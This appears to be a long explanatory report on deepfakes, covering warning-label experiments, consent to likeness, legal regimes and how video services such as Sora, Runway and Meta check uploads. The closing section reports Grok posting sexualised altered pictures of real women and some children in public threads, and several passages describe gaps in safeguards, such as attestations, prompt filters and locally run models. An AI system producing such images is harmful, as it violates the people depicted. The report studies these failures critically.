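Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments to test whether telling viewers that a video is fake prevents deception, as it should if deception depends on mistaking a fake for a recording. For the first two, they filmed an actor as a local official who admits in a bar to taking a bribe, then made a deepfake of the scene by swapping in another actor's face. For the third, they used a generator to make a vegan influencer appear to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read either a general warning that deepfakes exist or a specific warning that the video they were about to see was a deepfake.

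The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Clip | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real clip of the official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Real clip of the influencer | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

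In the second experiment, only 10.4 per cent of people judged the official guilty on the basis of a version in which noise covered his confession. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Some people may have disbelieved the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who said the clip was fake. Between 45 and 54 per cent of them still relied on it to find the person guilty.

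These viewers knew the clip was fake, but it still led them to a conclusion for which it gave no evidence, so a fake can deceive without seeming real. Perhaps a vivid confession is easier to remember than the reason for ignoring it. But the official was fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have treated the clip as part of a story they had to complete. A neighbour who learns that a clip of a real councillor is fake might find it easier to disregard.

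Warning people that the real clip of the official was a deepfake also reduced the share who relied on it from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. The general warning barely changed whether people thought a clip was fake, but it made them less willing to find the official guilty, even when the clip was real. A platform that puts such a warning on everything could therefore give wrongdoers some of the benefit that Schiff and colleagues looked for.

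*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was likely a deepfake lowered their belief in the politician's guilt, but it remained higher than in a group that saw no video.

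The second experiment added a voice-over that introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered belief in the accusation, but even combined with the warning, it removed only about half of the effect that the video had when it was unlabelled and she was introduced as a doctor. The researchers suggest that the warning left a gap in the story, because somebody had driven the car and the politician was the only suspect. If they are right, a correction would work better when it also explains what really happened.

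The warnings in these experiments filled the screen for at least five seconds, so a small label beside a clip on social media may be less effective. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* also found that the warnings did not enable viewers to look more closely and spot irregularities for themselves. A label's success may therefore depend on whether viewers trust whoever applied it.

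### A real room and an invented event

A harder test of the argument is a clip that opens with the resident's still of the councillor and shows her tearing up a petition, which she never did. A careful neighbour checks the clip against photographs of the council chamber and finds that the windows, crest and carpet pattern all match. The council's attendance record confirms that she was there on the date in the caption. Everything the neighbour has checked is true, but none of it shows whether she tore up the petition.

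The check can't distinguish a genuine clip from one generated from a genuine still, because both would pass. It is useful only against a clip generated from a written prompt, since a model is very unlikely to have learned what this particular chamber looks like.

| Check | Genuine clip | Generated from a prompt | Generated from the still |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room in the opening frame matches the chamber | Yes | Very unlikely | Yes |
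| Her jacket and the people behind her match other pictures of the meeting | Yes | Very unlikely | Yes, at the start |
| Parts of the room that appear only later match the chamber | Yes | Very unlikely | Only by luck |
| An independent recording shows her tearing the petition | Yes | No | No |

A viewer who makes this check can end up more convinced by a fake than one who doesn't. Suppose the clip is fake, but the neighbour starts with a 50 per cent chance that it is genuine, 40 per cent that it came from a prompt and 10 per cent that it came from a real still. If only one prompt-made clip in a hundred would match the room, the match nearly rules out a prompt and, by Bayes' rule, raises the neighbour's confidence that the clip is genuine to 83 per cent. A neighbour who knows how easily a still becomes a video might have started with 10 per cent for a prompt and 40 per cent for a still. The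 same match would then raise their confidence only to 55 per cent.

This example is hypothetical, but every generated clip in Runway's test also began with a real frame and continued with invented footage. People mistook 43.9 per cent of these clips for real footage. They could not investigate where the clips came from, and confirming the location would not have helped them.

A better check is to look at details the still could not have supplied. If the camera turns towards the back of the chamber, the video may show a door where the real room has a window. The resident can avoid this by keeping the camera steady. Independent records of the same moments are much harder to get round, and Habgood-Coote is right about this point, which the argument from realism leaves out. The council's webcast, the minutes and the accounts of people in the room can all be compared with one another, without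 anybody having to spot a fake by eye.

Without a webcast, people have to weigh the councillor's denial against a clip that gets the room, clothes and date right. But she could give the same reply if she really had torn up the petition and a neighbour had filmed it. She could say that anybody with a photograph of the meeting could have made the clip, so the matching details prove nothing against her.

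## What consent to the use of a likeness requires

If the resident labels the petition clip as generated and every neighbour believes the label, nobody will think the councillor tore anything up, but she may still object that the resident used her face without asking. Whether her complaint is fair depends on what asking her would have involved and why asking matters.

UK data-protection law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, quotes this definition to support a proposed ban on making digital copies of people without their permission. For a likeness, this definition means that the person shown must agree to a defined use, without pressure, and know what will happen to their face or voice. The same law lets people withdraw their consent later.

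### What this means for a photograph

The resident took the still, so they normally own the copyright and can truthfully state on an upload form that they hold the rights to it. But copyright protects the photograph, not the identity of the person in it, as the law firm CMS explains in *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026). Only the councillor can agree to the use of her face. If the still is used as a first frame, the people sitting behind her would also have to agree, since the generator may animate them.

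Children cannot always consent for themselves. Onwurah's proposal would not accept consent from anyone under 13. The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill on realistic digital replicas of people, would normally require a court to approve a licence for a child's likeness.

The councillor also has to know about the use. She knew that people might film a public meeting, but accepting that does not mean she accepted being depicted in generated video. Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at face value* that people who make a picture public do not permit every use of it. Somebody who posted a holiday photograph in 2015 could hardly have anticipated a program that turns one photograph into a video of them.

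Informed consent is harder because generation is partly random, so not even the user knows in advance what a clip will look like. The councillor might approve a prompt in which she laughs, then find that the clip shows her sneering. She needs either to see the clip before anyone else does or to set firm limits on what it may show.

How much she has agreed to depends on how the resident uses the picture. If she lets the resident use the still as the first frame of a clip in which she nods, she has agreed to one picture and one action. If the resident instead uses the still as a reference for her appearance, the clip can show her in any scene, so "you can use my photo" sets almost no limit. A useful permission would state what kinds of scene she accepts, who may make and see them, and when the permission ends. The Senate bill would require a written licence with a "reasonably specific description"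 of the intended uses.

People can withdraw consent most easily when a service stores the reference material for their likeness and can delete it. OpenAI's Sora, for example, let people revoke access to their likeness. But deleting the reference material does not remove clips that others have downloaded. Withdrawing consent is even harder when someone has trained a LoRA, a type of model add-on, on a person's face, because anyone may have copied the file.

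Legal approaches also differ on withdrawing consent. Under UK data-protection law, people can withdraw it at any time, although earlier uses remain lawful. The Senate bill treats permission as a licence lasting up to ten years, and would let replicas made under it stay in use on the same terms after it expires. One compromise is to let people stop new clips but not recall finished ones. That seems fair for a feature film that hundreds of people worked on, but not for an intimate clip, because every further showing adds to the harm.

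### Why a labelled fake can still wrong somebody

Deepfakes are usually considered wrong because they cause harm. A label may not prevent all of it, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that many viewers relied on a confession they knew to be fake. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) reports a growing view among researchers that the central harm of sexual deepfakes lies in making and circulating them without consent, rather than in deceiving viewers.

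In 2020, the philosopher Carl Öhman tested whether harm explains why it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent. He imagined a case without the ordinary harms, in which a man makes such a clip from pictures a woman posted online, and the technology guarantees that she will never find out and nobody else will ever see it. Öhman expects most people to think that the man has still done something wrong. Yet most people do not condemn a private sexual fantasy about her, which she would not discover either. Anyone who condemns the clip but permits the fantasy has to explain the difference.

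Öhman answers that the clip belongs to a wider system that degrades women, and that private acts get part of their moral significance from that system. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains why many sexual deepfakes are so serious. But a rich, white, heterosexual man would also have a complaint if somebody made such a clip of him, so the oppression of women cannot be the whole explanation.

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. It matters whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether the clip deceives viewers and why somebody made it. For de Ruiter, the distinctive wrong is using data about a person's face or voice to show them in a way they would object to. De Ruiter thinks people have a right to protection from this because faces and voices are so closely tied to identity.

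Under De Ruiter's account, the label alone does not make the petition clip acceptable, because it removes the deception but the councillor may still not want to be shown as someone who destroys petitions. She may not mind a clip of herself dancing. The resident could guess which clips she would accept, but asking her is more reliable.

Kirkpatrick argues that this explains why it is wrong to distribute a deepfake, but not why it is wrong to make one that nobody sees. It also has difficulty explaining why accurate deepfakes are wrong. Suppose a pornographic actor has performed a scene and sold it. Somebody films a body double repeating the scene exactly, then puts the actor's face on the double. The clip conveys nothing false about what the actor has done, and the original is already public, but Kirkpatrick thinks the deepfake still wrongs the actor.

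He compares the clip to a forged cheque. If a man owes you £50 and you forge his signature on a cheque for £50, you get only what he owes you, but you have still taken a decision that belonged to him. Kirkpatrick's argument about deepfakes runs roughly as follows:

1. People have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice to generate new performances.
2. Overriding that interest wrongs them even if it does no further harm, just as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner without breaking anything.
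3. Making a deepfake without permission overrides it.
4. A label tells viewers that the clip is generated, but does not supply the missing permission.

A labelled deepfake made without permission therefore still wrongs its subject. The forged cheque supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it takes money from the man's account, whereas nobody treats a clearly labelled clip as the councillor's own act. A cheque with "specimen" printed across it might be a closer comparison. The case for requiring permission then rests on the claim that using her as material for a clip is wrong in itself, which is most convincing when the clip is sexual or degrading.

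Kirkpatrick answers the puzzle about fantasies by arguing that a fantasy stays in the mind, while a deepfake is an object in the world, made by processing somebody's face. He admits that this may not persuade people who don't already think private deepfakes are wrong. He quotes Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, who doubt that making a deepfake and keeping it private is inherently wrong.

A simpler difference is that a clip, unlike a fantasy, can leak. Öhman's case deliberately excludes this risk, but no real technology can guarantee that a file will stay private. The man's laptop may be stolen, or he may decide to share the clip after a quarrel. That risk to the woman is enough to justify asking her permission in practice, even for people who reject Kirkpatrick's theory.

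### Satire, public figures and resemblance

On Kirkpatrick's view, a realistic generated comedy sketch needs the permission of the person it shows, however obvious the joke, but a caricature does not. A cartoonist depicts a politician through an interpretation that depends on the artist's skill, and nobody takes the cartoon for a performance by the politician. A generator simulates the politician, using data about their face to produce what looks like their performance. Kirkpatrick is replying to the objection that satirists cannot be expected to ask permission, since the people they mock would often refuse.

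The distinction is hard to maintain when different methods give the same result. A visual-effects artist could build a digital model of the councillor by hand and produce a clip identical to the resident's. The councillor would have the same complaint about both, which suggests that the realistic performance matters more than the algorithm. It also seems better to let satire sometimes outweigh the need for permission than to forbid it whenever it looks real. Satire can justify a clip of the councillor feeding petitions to a crocodile, because the clip comments on her public conduct and fools nobody, but it does little to justify a sexual clip of her.

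Public figures have to accept more attention than other people, but normally for things they have done. The councillor cannot stop a newspaper from reporting her vote or a blogger from criticising it, but her office gives nobody a reason to invent a bribe. Being well known makes her picture easier to obtain but does not change what she has agreed to.

In Kirkpatrick's view, people's right over their likeness covers only the use of their own features as material for a generator. This limit answers the objection that nobody owns a type of face. If people could forbid every image that looked like them, one identical twin could stop the other from appearing in a film. Kirkpatrick also allows somebody to show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph or to paint a celebrity from a photograph.

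### Five difficult cases

A text prompt can produce a lookalike of a real person by accident. A request for a stern councillor with short grey hair and red glasses, for example, may produce someone who resembles a real councillor. If the model learned nothing from pictures of her, the user has not used her likeness and does not need her consent. If the user then notices the resemblance and posts the clip under her name, the user is using her likeness and needs her consent. A prompt that describes Einstein without naming him also uses a likeness, because the user intends to depict him from the start and relies on what the model has learned about his face.

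American courts have protected people even when the imitation used no recording of them. In 1988 an appeals court sided with the singer Bette Midler after Ford hired one of her backup singers to imitate her in an advertisement. Four years later the same court let the television presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over a robot in a blonde wig, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining right of publicity*. One judge warned that the right of publicity had become too broad. These cases concerned whom the advertiser meant to evoke, and the same question is a sensible test for prompts.

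A dead person cannot consent, so permission has to come from their earlier wishes or from their heirs. The person's own wishes are the better basis. An actor who left written instructions for a posthumous role has consented to it, but if the estate sells the actor's face to a drinks company, it has only exercised a legal right. A family that wants a generated clip of a relative for her funeral could at least consider what she would have thought of it.

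An edit can misrepresent bystanders in a source clip even if it doesn't change how they look. When the resident turns the agenda in the councillor's hands into banknotes, the man behind her may look exactly as he did in the recording, but he now appears to be watching a bribe. The councillor cannot consent on his behalf, and he may have as much to lose as she does. Blurring his face or replacing him with an invented person would solve most of the problem. His claim is stronger if the editor regenerates the whole clip and makes him smile at the money, because the video then shows him reacting in a way he never did.

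When a generator copies a dancer's movements but not their face, viewers usually cannot tell who the dancer was, so the dancer's complaint is mainly about credit and payment for their work, more than identity. But if the movements are distinctive enough to identify the dancer, they have the same reason to object as someone whose face was used. Sexual clips are another exception. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes "frankenporn", which combines parts of different women into a figure who cannot consent to anything. The woman whose face is used and the woman whose body is used both need to have agreed.

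An actor who lets a studio make a younger replica of them for one film has not consented to its use in a sequel, an advertisement or a nude scene that the contract never mentioned. California's AB 2602 voids some vague clauses that would let a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. According to Rijo, a 2025 union agreement for American commercials requires 48 hours' notice and written consent, and entitles the performer to one and a half times the basic session fee when a replica replaces in-person work.

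A specific contract does not ensure that the actor agreed freely. If every studio requires a scan, an actor who refuses gives up the job. A union can bargain over this more effectively than a single actor. Members of Equity, the British performers' union, were voting in November on a film and television agreement that included protections against digital scanning, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026).

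### What the law protects

The law only partly follows these principles. The table compares existing law in the United States and Britain with two proposals. Denmark's entry describes the government's 2025 draft, whose terms may since have changed in parliament.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Against what | Main exceptions | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Identifiable people in intimate images | Publishing such images, real or generated, without consent, or threatening to | For adults, matters of public concern and things they had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially | Prosecutors; platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request |
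| US NO FAKES bill | Everyone, including the dead for a limited time | Distributing a realistic replica without permission | News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody; fleeting use | The person or their heirs, by suing or notifying a platform |
| US state publicity rights | Depends on the state | Mainly commercial use of a person's identity | Depends on the state and on free-speech law | The person or, in some states, their heirs |
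| Danish draft of 2025 | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Publishing realistic digital imitations without consent | Satire, parody and social criticism, unless seriously harmful misinformation | The person or their heirs, by complaining or suing |
| UK law | Depends on the type of claim | Mainly intimate images, misuse of personal data, defamation and false endorsement | Depends on the type of claim | Police for crimes; otherwise usually the person or a regulator |

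The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and its requirement that platforms remove images took effect a year later. For generated images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Act would not apply to Öhman's case, because the man never publishes the clip or threatens to. It might not help Kirkpatrick's actor either, since the actor had already performed the same scene commercially. English law goes further, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if nobody else sees it.

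The NO FAKES bill comes closest to Kirkpatrick's view, because it would give every American a property right in their voice and visual likeness. It would cover only replicas made available to the public. People could license the right but not sell it outright during their lifetime. After death it would last ten years, and heirs could renew it in five-year periods, up to 70 years in total, if they showed that the likeness was still in public use. A film still on sale would count as public use, so a star's heirs could keep the right for decades, while the councillor's heirs would probably lose it after ten years.

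Under the bill, a replica must be "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. That would probably exclude a dancer whose movements appear on somebody else's body. Somebody who made a lookalike by accident would not be liable unless they knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that the clip was an unauthorised replica. A bystander who appeared only fleetingly would have a weak claim. The exceptions for news and satire would not apply to sexually explicit replicas.

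Companies that sell general-purpose generators would also avoid liability under the bill unless they designed or advertised them mainly for making unauthorised replicas of particular people. According to CMS, an individual who distributed a replica would owe $5,000 for each work, and a company $25,000. A user could challenge a takedown, and the platform would then have to restore the clip within 14 days unless the person shown went to court.

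The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it without a formal vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, as Raw Story reported in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He feared it could cover satire or the generated videos that Donald Trump shares. The bill exempts satire, but platforms would have to decide quickly whether a clip qualifies, and would risk a lawsuit if they left it up. Cruz's concern is therefore reasonable, but he had earlier supported it with a poor example, videos in which the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt appeared as Batman. Pratt didn't need anyone's permission to use his own likeness.

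Until Congress acts, Americans mostly depend on state law. Rijo cites a study that found that 35 states recognised a right of publicity as of 2020. This right usually covers advertising and products, so it helps an actor whose face is used in an advertisement more than a councillor whose face appears in a neighbour's joke. Protection lasts 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California and 100 in Oklahoma, and may last indefinitely in Tennessee. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also covers simulated voices, and makes people liable for distributing tools made primarily to copy somebody's voice or likeness without permission. *Is This Real?* notes that some states have separate laws on impersonating election candidates, which could matter to a councillor during a campaign.

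Britain has no general right to one's own image, and CMS describes the existing law as a patchwork with several gaps. Performers' rights cover recordings of a performance and may not apply when a generator produces an entirely new performance. A claim for passing off, the rule against false endorsement, helps famous people with a commercial reputation but rarely anyone else. In March, the government proposed to explore a new right against digital replicas. It had planned to start a consultation in the summer but had not done so by 13 October, when a parliamentary committee chair asked about the delay, according to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

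In November, Equity published an open letter asking for "personality rights" over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. More than 6,000 people had signed it by 30 November, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet (Bryant, 2026, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*). The full text, in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, asks for these rights for everyone, including politicians and members of the public, and for people to be able to stop others from making malicious replicas of them.

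Protecting movements would help the dancer, whom the NO FAKES bill would probably not cover. But the letter does not explain when a replica is malicious, how long the right should last or what satirists could still do. A broad right over mannerisms could threaten impressionists, who copy them for a living. The signatories also claim that "there are no protections in place", but protections do exist for intimate images, and the claim is overstated for other uses of a likeness.

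Current law gives the councillor little recourse against the resident's labelled petition clip, a gap that these proposals would fill. The Take It Down Act does not apply because the clip isn't intimate, and most state publicity rights do not apply because the resident isn't selling anything. In Britain, the label weakens a defamation claim, because viewers won't believe the councillor tore up the petition. She might have a data-protection claim once the resident posts the clip publicly. The NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft would give her a more direct claim, since neither requires the clip to deceive anybody, though the resident could reply that it is satire. To bring any of these claims, she would first have to find out that the clip exists.

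## How services check the references that users upload

A video service could spare the councillor this search by refusing to make the clip. It can check the resident's still and prompt before generating any footage, and the finished clip before releasing it. But a program cannot observe an agreement between two people, so each check relies on indirect evidence of permission or harm.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
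|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The text names a blocked person or asks for banned content | Whom an uploaded picture shows |
| Blocking recognisable faces | The picture contains a realistic face | Whether that person agreed |
| Matching against public figures | The face resembles somebody on a list | Anything about people who are not on it |
| Proof of identity | The uploader is the person shown | Whether bystanders agreed |
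| Uploader's declaration | The uploader promised that they had permission | Whether the promise is true |
| Age estimation | Somebody looks young | Their actual age |
| Review of the finished clip | The clip contains nudity, violence or other banned material | Whether the event happened |

A prompt filter may be a list of names or a classifier, a program trained to sort text or images into categories. It can stop a request for a named film star. But the resident's prompt might only be "she tears up the paper and laughs", with the woman's identity and other details coming from the still.

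Blocking every upload that shows a recognisable face would keep out the councillor's still and also protect the people sitting behind her. The program only has to detect a face, not identify it. However, the councillor could no longer animate her own photograph.

A service that wants to allow some faces can compare each upload with stored pictures of public figures. Long lists cause false alarms. Suppose the program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and the list holds 10,000 public figures. If the errors are independent, the chance that a private person's photograph matches somebody on the list is

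1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. Requiring a closer match would lower this figure but miss more pictures of public figures. The councillor is probably not on the list anyway, so her still would pass.

Proof of identity only requires comparing the uploader with the likeness they want to use. The resident should fail this check because the face is the councillor's. If the councillor uploaded the still herself, she would pass, but the man behind her would not have agreed to anything. Passing also doesn't show that she acted freely or understood how others would use her likeness.

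### Sora 2's rules for each kind of input

OpenAI released Sora 2 and a social app for sharing its clips on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes launch rules that depended on the type of input. The service did not offer video-to-video generation, restricted uploads of photographs that realistically showed a person, and blocked text prompts for public figures. Users could put a real person in a clip only if that person had agreed to take part, through a feature called "cameo", later renamed "characters".

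Users of OpenAI's Sora app who recorded a cameo, which captured their appearance and voice, had to follow a series of instructions that authenticated them. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) describes this as a precaution against impersonation. They could let friends use the cameo, and the app notified them when somebody did. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could withdraw access at any time, and could see and delete any video that included them, including other users' drafts.

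Other checks looked at the content. Classifiers examined prompts, and a second set of programs examined the finished video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. The second set included a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, which could block a harmful clip even if the prompt had seemed innocent. Little in the petition clip would have triggered these checks, since it shows a clothed woman tearing up some paper. OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive content depends on context and is hard for classifiers to detect.

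The service applied stricter limits to users it believed were under 18, and also when a classifier detected a possible child in an uploaded image or a cameo. Such a classifier could mistake a young-looking adult for a child or miss a 16-year-old who looked 25. Restricting an adult needlessly does less harm than missing a child, so it makes sense to apply the stricter limits when age is uncertain.

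### What OpenAI measured

To test its content checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers trying to produce banned material. It ran them through a version of the model built to comply with requests, graded the clips and turned them into an automated test. Across six categories, the share of unsafe clips that the checks blocked ranged from 95.1 per cent for violence and gore to 99.7 per cent for self-harm. The checks allowed between 94.6 and 99.1 per cent of harmless clips.

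In OpenAI's test, the checks for sexual content that used a likeness blocked 98.4 per cent of unsafe clips and allowed 97.6 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose a service with these error rates receives a million requests, 1,000 of them for a sexual clip of a real person. It would stop 984 of those and miss 16. It would also block 2.4 per cent of the 999,000 harmless requests, or nearly 24,000. The harmless clips in the test may have been unusually hard to judge, so the real number of false alarms could be much lower. Still, the example shows why a company might hesitate to make its checks stricter, even when some harmful clips get through.

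None of the six categories measured consent. The results do not show what share of impostors passed the cameo check or how often real people appeared in clips without opting in.

During Sora 2's invitation-only launch, users generated footage of the actor Bryan Cranston, even though OpenAI already required performers to opt in, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. The software had failed to enforce that policy. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2* (2025) reported on 20 October that OpenAI had expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards.

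### People who cannot opt in

OpenAI at first let users depict dead historical figures, who cannot record a cameo, without permission from their families. KUOW reported that within three weeks, fake clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police had spread across social media. His daughter Bernice King objected to what she called "demeaning, disjointed" uses of his image, according to Fortune (2025). On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the app would block videos of him.

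Because the app restricted photographs of people, users presumably reached King through text prompts, so a check on uploads would not have helped.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported that OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but said public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. OpenAI let estates ask for the people they represent to be excluded, which left families to discover the problem and complain. An estate's veto can also block serious criticism of a dead politician as easily as a fake clip of him shoplifting, so it is a poor way to protect the free speech OpenAI had in mind.

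### Photographs of friends, and the closure

OpenAI later relaxed its rule on photographs, announcing in *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) that users could animate pictures of family and friends after attesting that the people shown had consented. Content limits were stricter for these clips than for those made with characters, and stricter still for pictures of young-looking people.

An attestation gives a company grounds to penalise a user who lied, but the company cannot detect the lie from the attestation. OpenAI could not have learned from the still whether the resident had asked the councillor or anyone behind her.

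The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app shut on 26 April, and the API, which let other companies' software use the model, shut on 24 September. OpenAI's statement to CBS News, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, referred to the company's focus and growing demand for computing power. CBS also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the app was losing popularity. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that Sora used a lot of computing power, and the technology site The Decoder linked the closure to a shift towards coding tools and business customers. None of these accounts attributes the closure to safety problems or the disputes over likeness.

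### Runway, Google and ByteDance

Runway's API has a setting for public figures called "public_figure_threshold". Cloudflare's developer guide, *RunwayML Gen-4.5*, sets it to "low" in an example prompt for a video of a press conference. The guide does not define the setting, so it is unclear whether "low" blocks more faces or fewer. It would block more if the threshold is how closely a face must resemble a public figure to be blocked, but fewer if "low" means a low level of strictness.

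Either way, the setting concerns public figures and would probably not protect the councillor. According to the same guide, a developer can supply a first frame as a web address. None of the listed parameters records whether the people in the picture consented, so any consent check has to happen elsewhere.

Google's demonstration of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash turned one photograph of a fashion model into a clip of her, but it does not show what an ordinary user must prove before uploading a photograph of someone else. Checks on uploads matter even more for ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, because a single request can include 30 pictures, which may show dozens of people.

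### Meta and the dispute over defaults

Meta briefly tried the opposite of Sora's cameo rule. On 7 July 2026, it released Muse Image, an image generator that let users depict any adult with a public Instagram account by tagging the account. People were included unless they opted out, and Meta did not notify them when somebody used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Muse Image makes still pictures, but a video generator can use one as a first frame.

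The talent agency CAA objected the next day, saying that nobody should use a person's name, likeness, voice or creative work without "clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). It asked Meta to "make protection the default on Muse Image, not the exception" (Tubefilter, 2026). It also wanted creators to be able to set restrictions and monitor how others used their likeness, as Sora's characters feature had allowed. CAA has a commercial interest, since its clients can sell permission only if companies have to ask for it. But the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, which has no such clients, made much the same complaint.

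Meta replied that it had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that SAG-AFTRA called anything short of a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. Meta withdrew the tagging feature on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark".

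Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) explains that Muse Image users can still combine several reference pictures, including pictures of people. The withdrawal therefore removed a convenient source of faces but did not stop users from using real people as references. In November, Meta added a feature that makes videos of a user's own avatar dancing, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*. This raises fewer problems than tagging a stranger because users start from an avatar of themselves.

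The practical argument for an opt-out is that few people volunteer for a new feature, so a tool that uses other people's pictures would have little material if they all had to opt in. But if few people change their settings, most of those included have never made a decision. Opting out also takes more work with each new service. If ten companies adopted the rule, the councillor would have to find ten settings, some in products she had never heard of. Meta's setting belonged to an Instagram account, so it presumably didn't help someone without an account who appeared in a friend's public photographs. The Decoder doubted that an opt-out would satisfy European data-protection law.

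Opt-out and opt-in rules also need different technology. To respect an opt-out for a face, wherever the picture comes from, a service must recognise the people who have objected, which means storing information about their faces. An opt-in service can block every real face except those of people who have registered. This protects people the company has no record of, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

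An opt-in rule is the better default for private people, but it needs an exception for satire of public figures, who could otherwise block it by not registering. Deciding which clips qualify would be hard to automate.

### Models that run on the user's own computer

All these checks depend on the company receiving the request. Sora's filters were programs separate from the video model, and OpenAI ran them on its own servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on their own computer. The developer then never receives the prompt or the picture, so it cannot verify the user's identity or block the finished clip.

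People can download Alibaba's Wan 2.1, so adding a face check to Alibaba's own website would not change the copies they already have. Alibaba also cannot withdraw those copies, whereas OpenAI could close Sora to everyone on a fixed date.

Developers can filter explicit material out of the training data before they release a model, as OpenAI did for Sora 2. They can also forbid unauthorised replicas in the licence, but they may never learn that somebody has broken it. A company that offers a downloaded model as an online service can add the same checks as any other provider, but those checks protect the councillor only from people who use that service.

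## How generated footage is misused

People can make footage that wrongs others when a service's checks fail or when they run the generator on their own computer. A political campaign could use the same model to generate a handshake, saving the price of stock footage, or to show an opponent giving a speech he never gave, so it is more useful to define misuse by the wrong done than by the software used. Four kinds matter most here: sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, false endorsement and fraud, political deception, and invented news footage.

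One clip can involve more than one kind of misuse. A lifestyle creator is suing the underwear company EBY, for which she had agreed to be a brand ambassador, according to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*. She alleges that the company made a deepfake of her and posted a video in which she appeared partially nude. If she is right, the video was both a false advertisement and a sexual image made without her consent.

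### Sexual images of real people and of children

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the altered pictures, some of which sexualised children, in the same public threads.

In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. X first limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying subscribers, which makes users easier to trace but doesn't establish consent. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

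The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has long criticised X, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the pictures Grok posted were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children implies only about 100 such pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20 per cent too high or too low.

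The larger figure combines altered photographs of real women with pictures of invented people, so it is not a count of victims. The group made its estimate without looking at the prompts or the source pictures, and some users may have altered photographs of themselves. The group's definition of "sexualised" also included people in swimwear.

Most of the women who complained had posted an ordinary photograph, and Grok could make a fake from that alone. Anyone reading the thread could see the request and knew the picture was fake, so deception had little to do with the harm. Most of the pictures were stills, though users could animate them.

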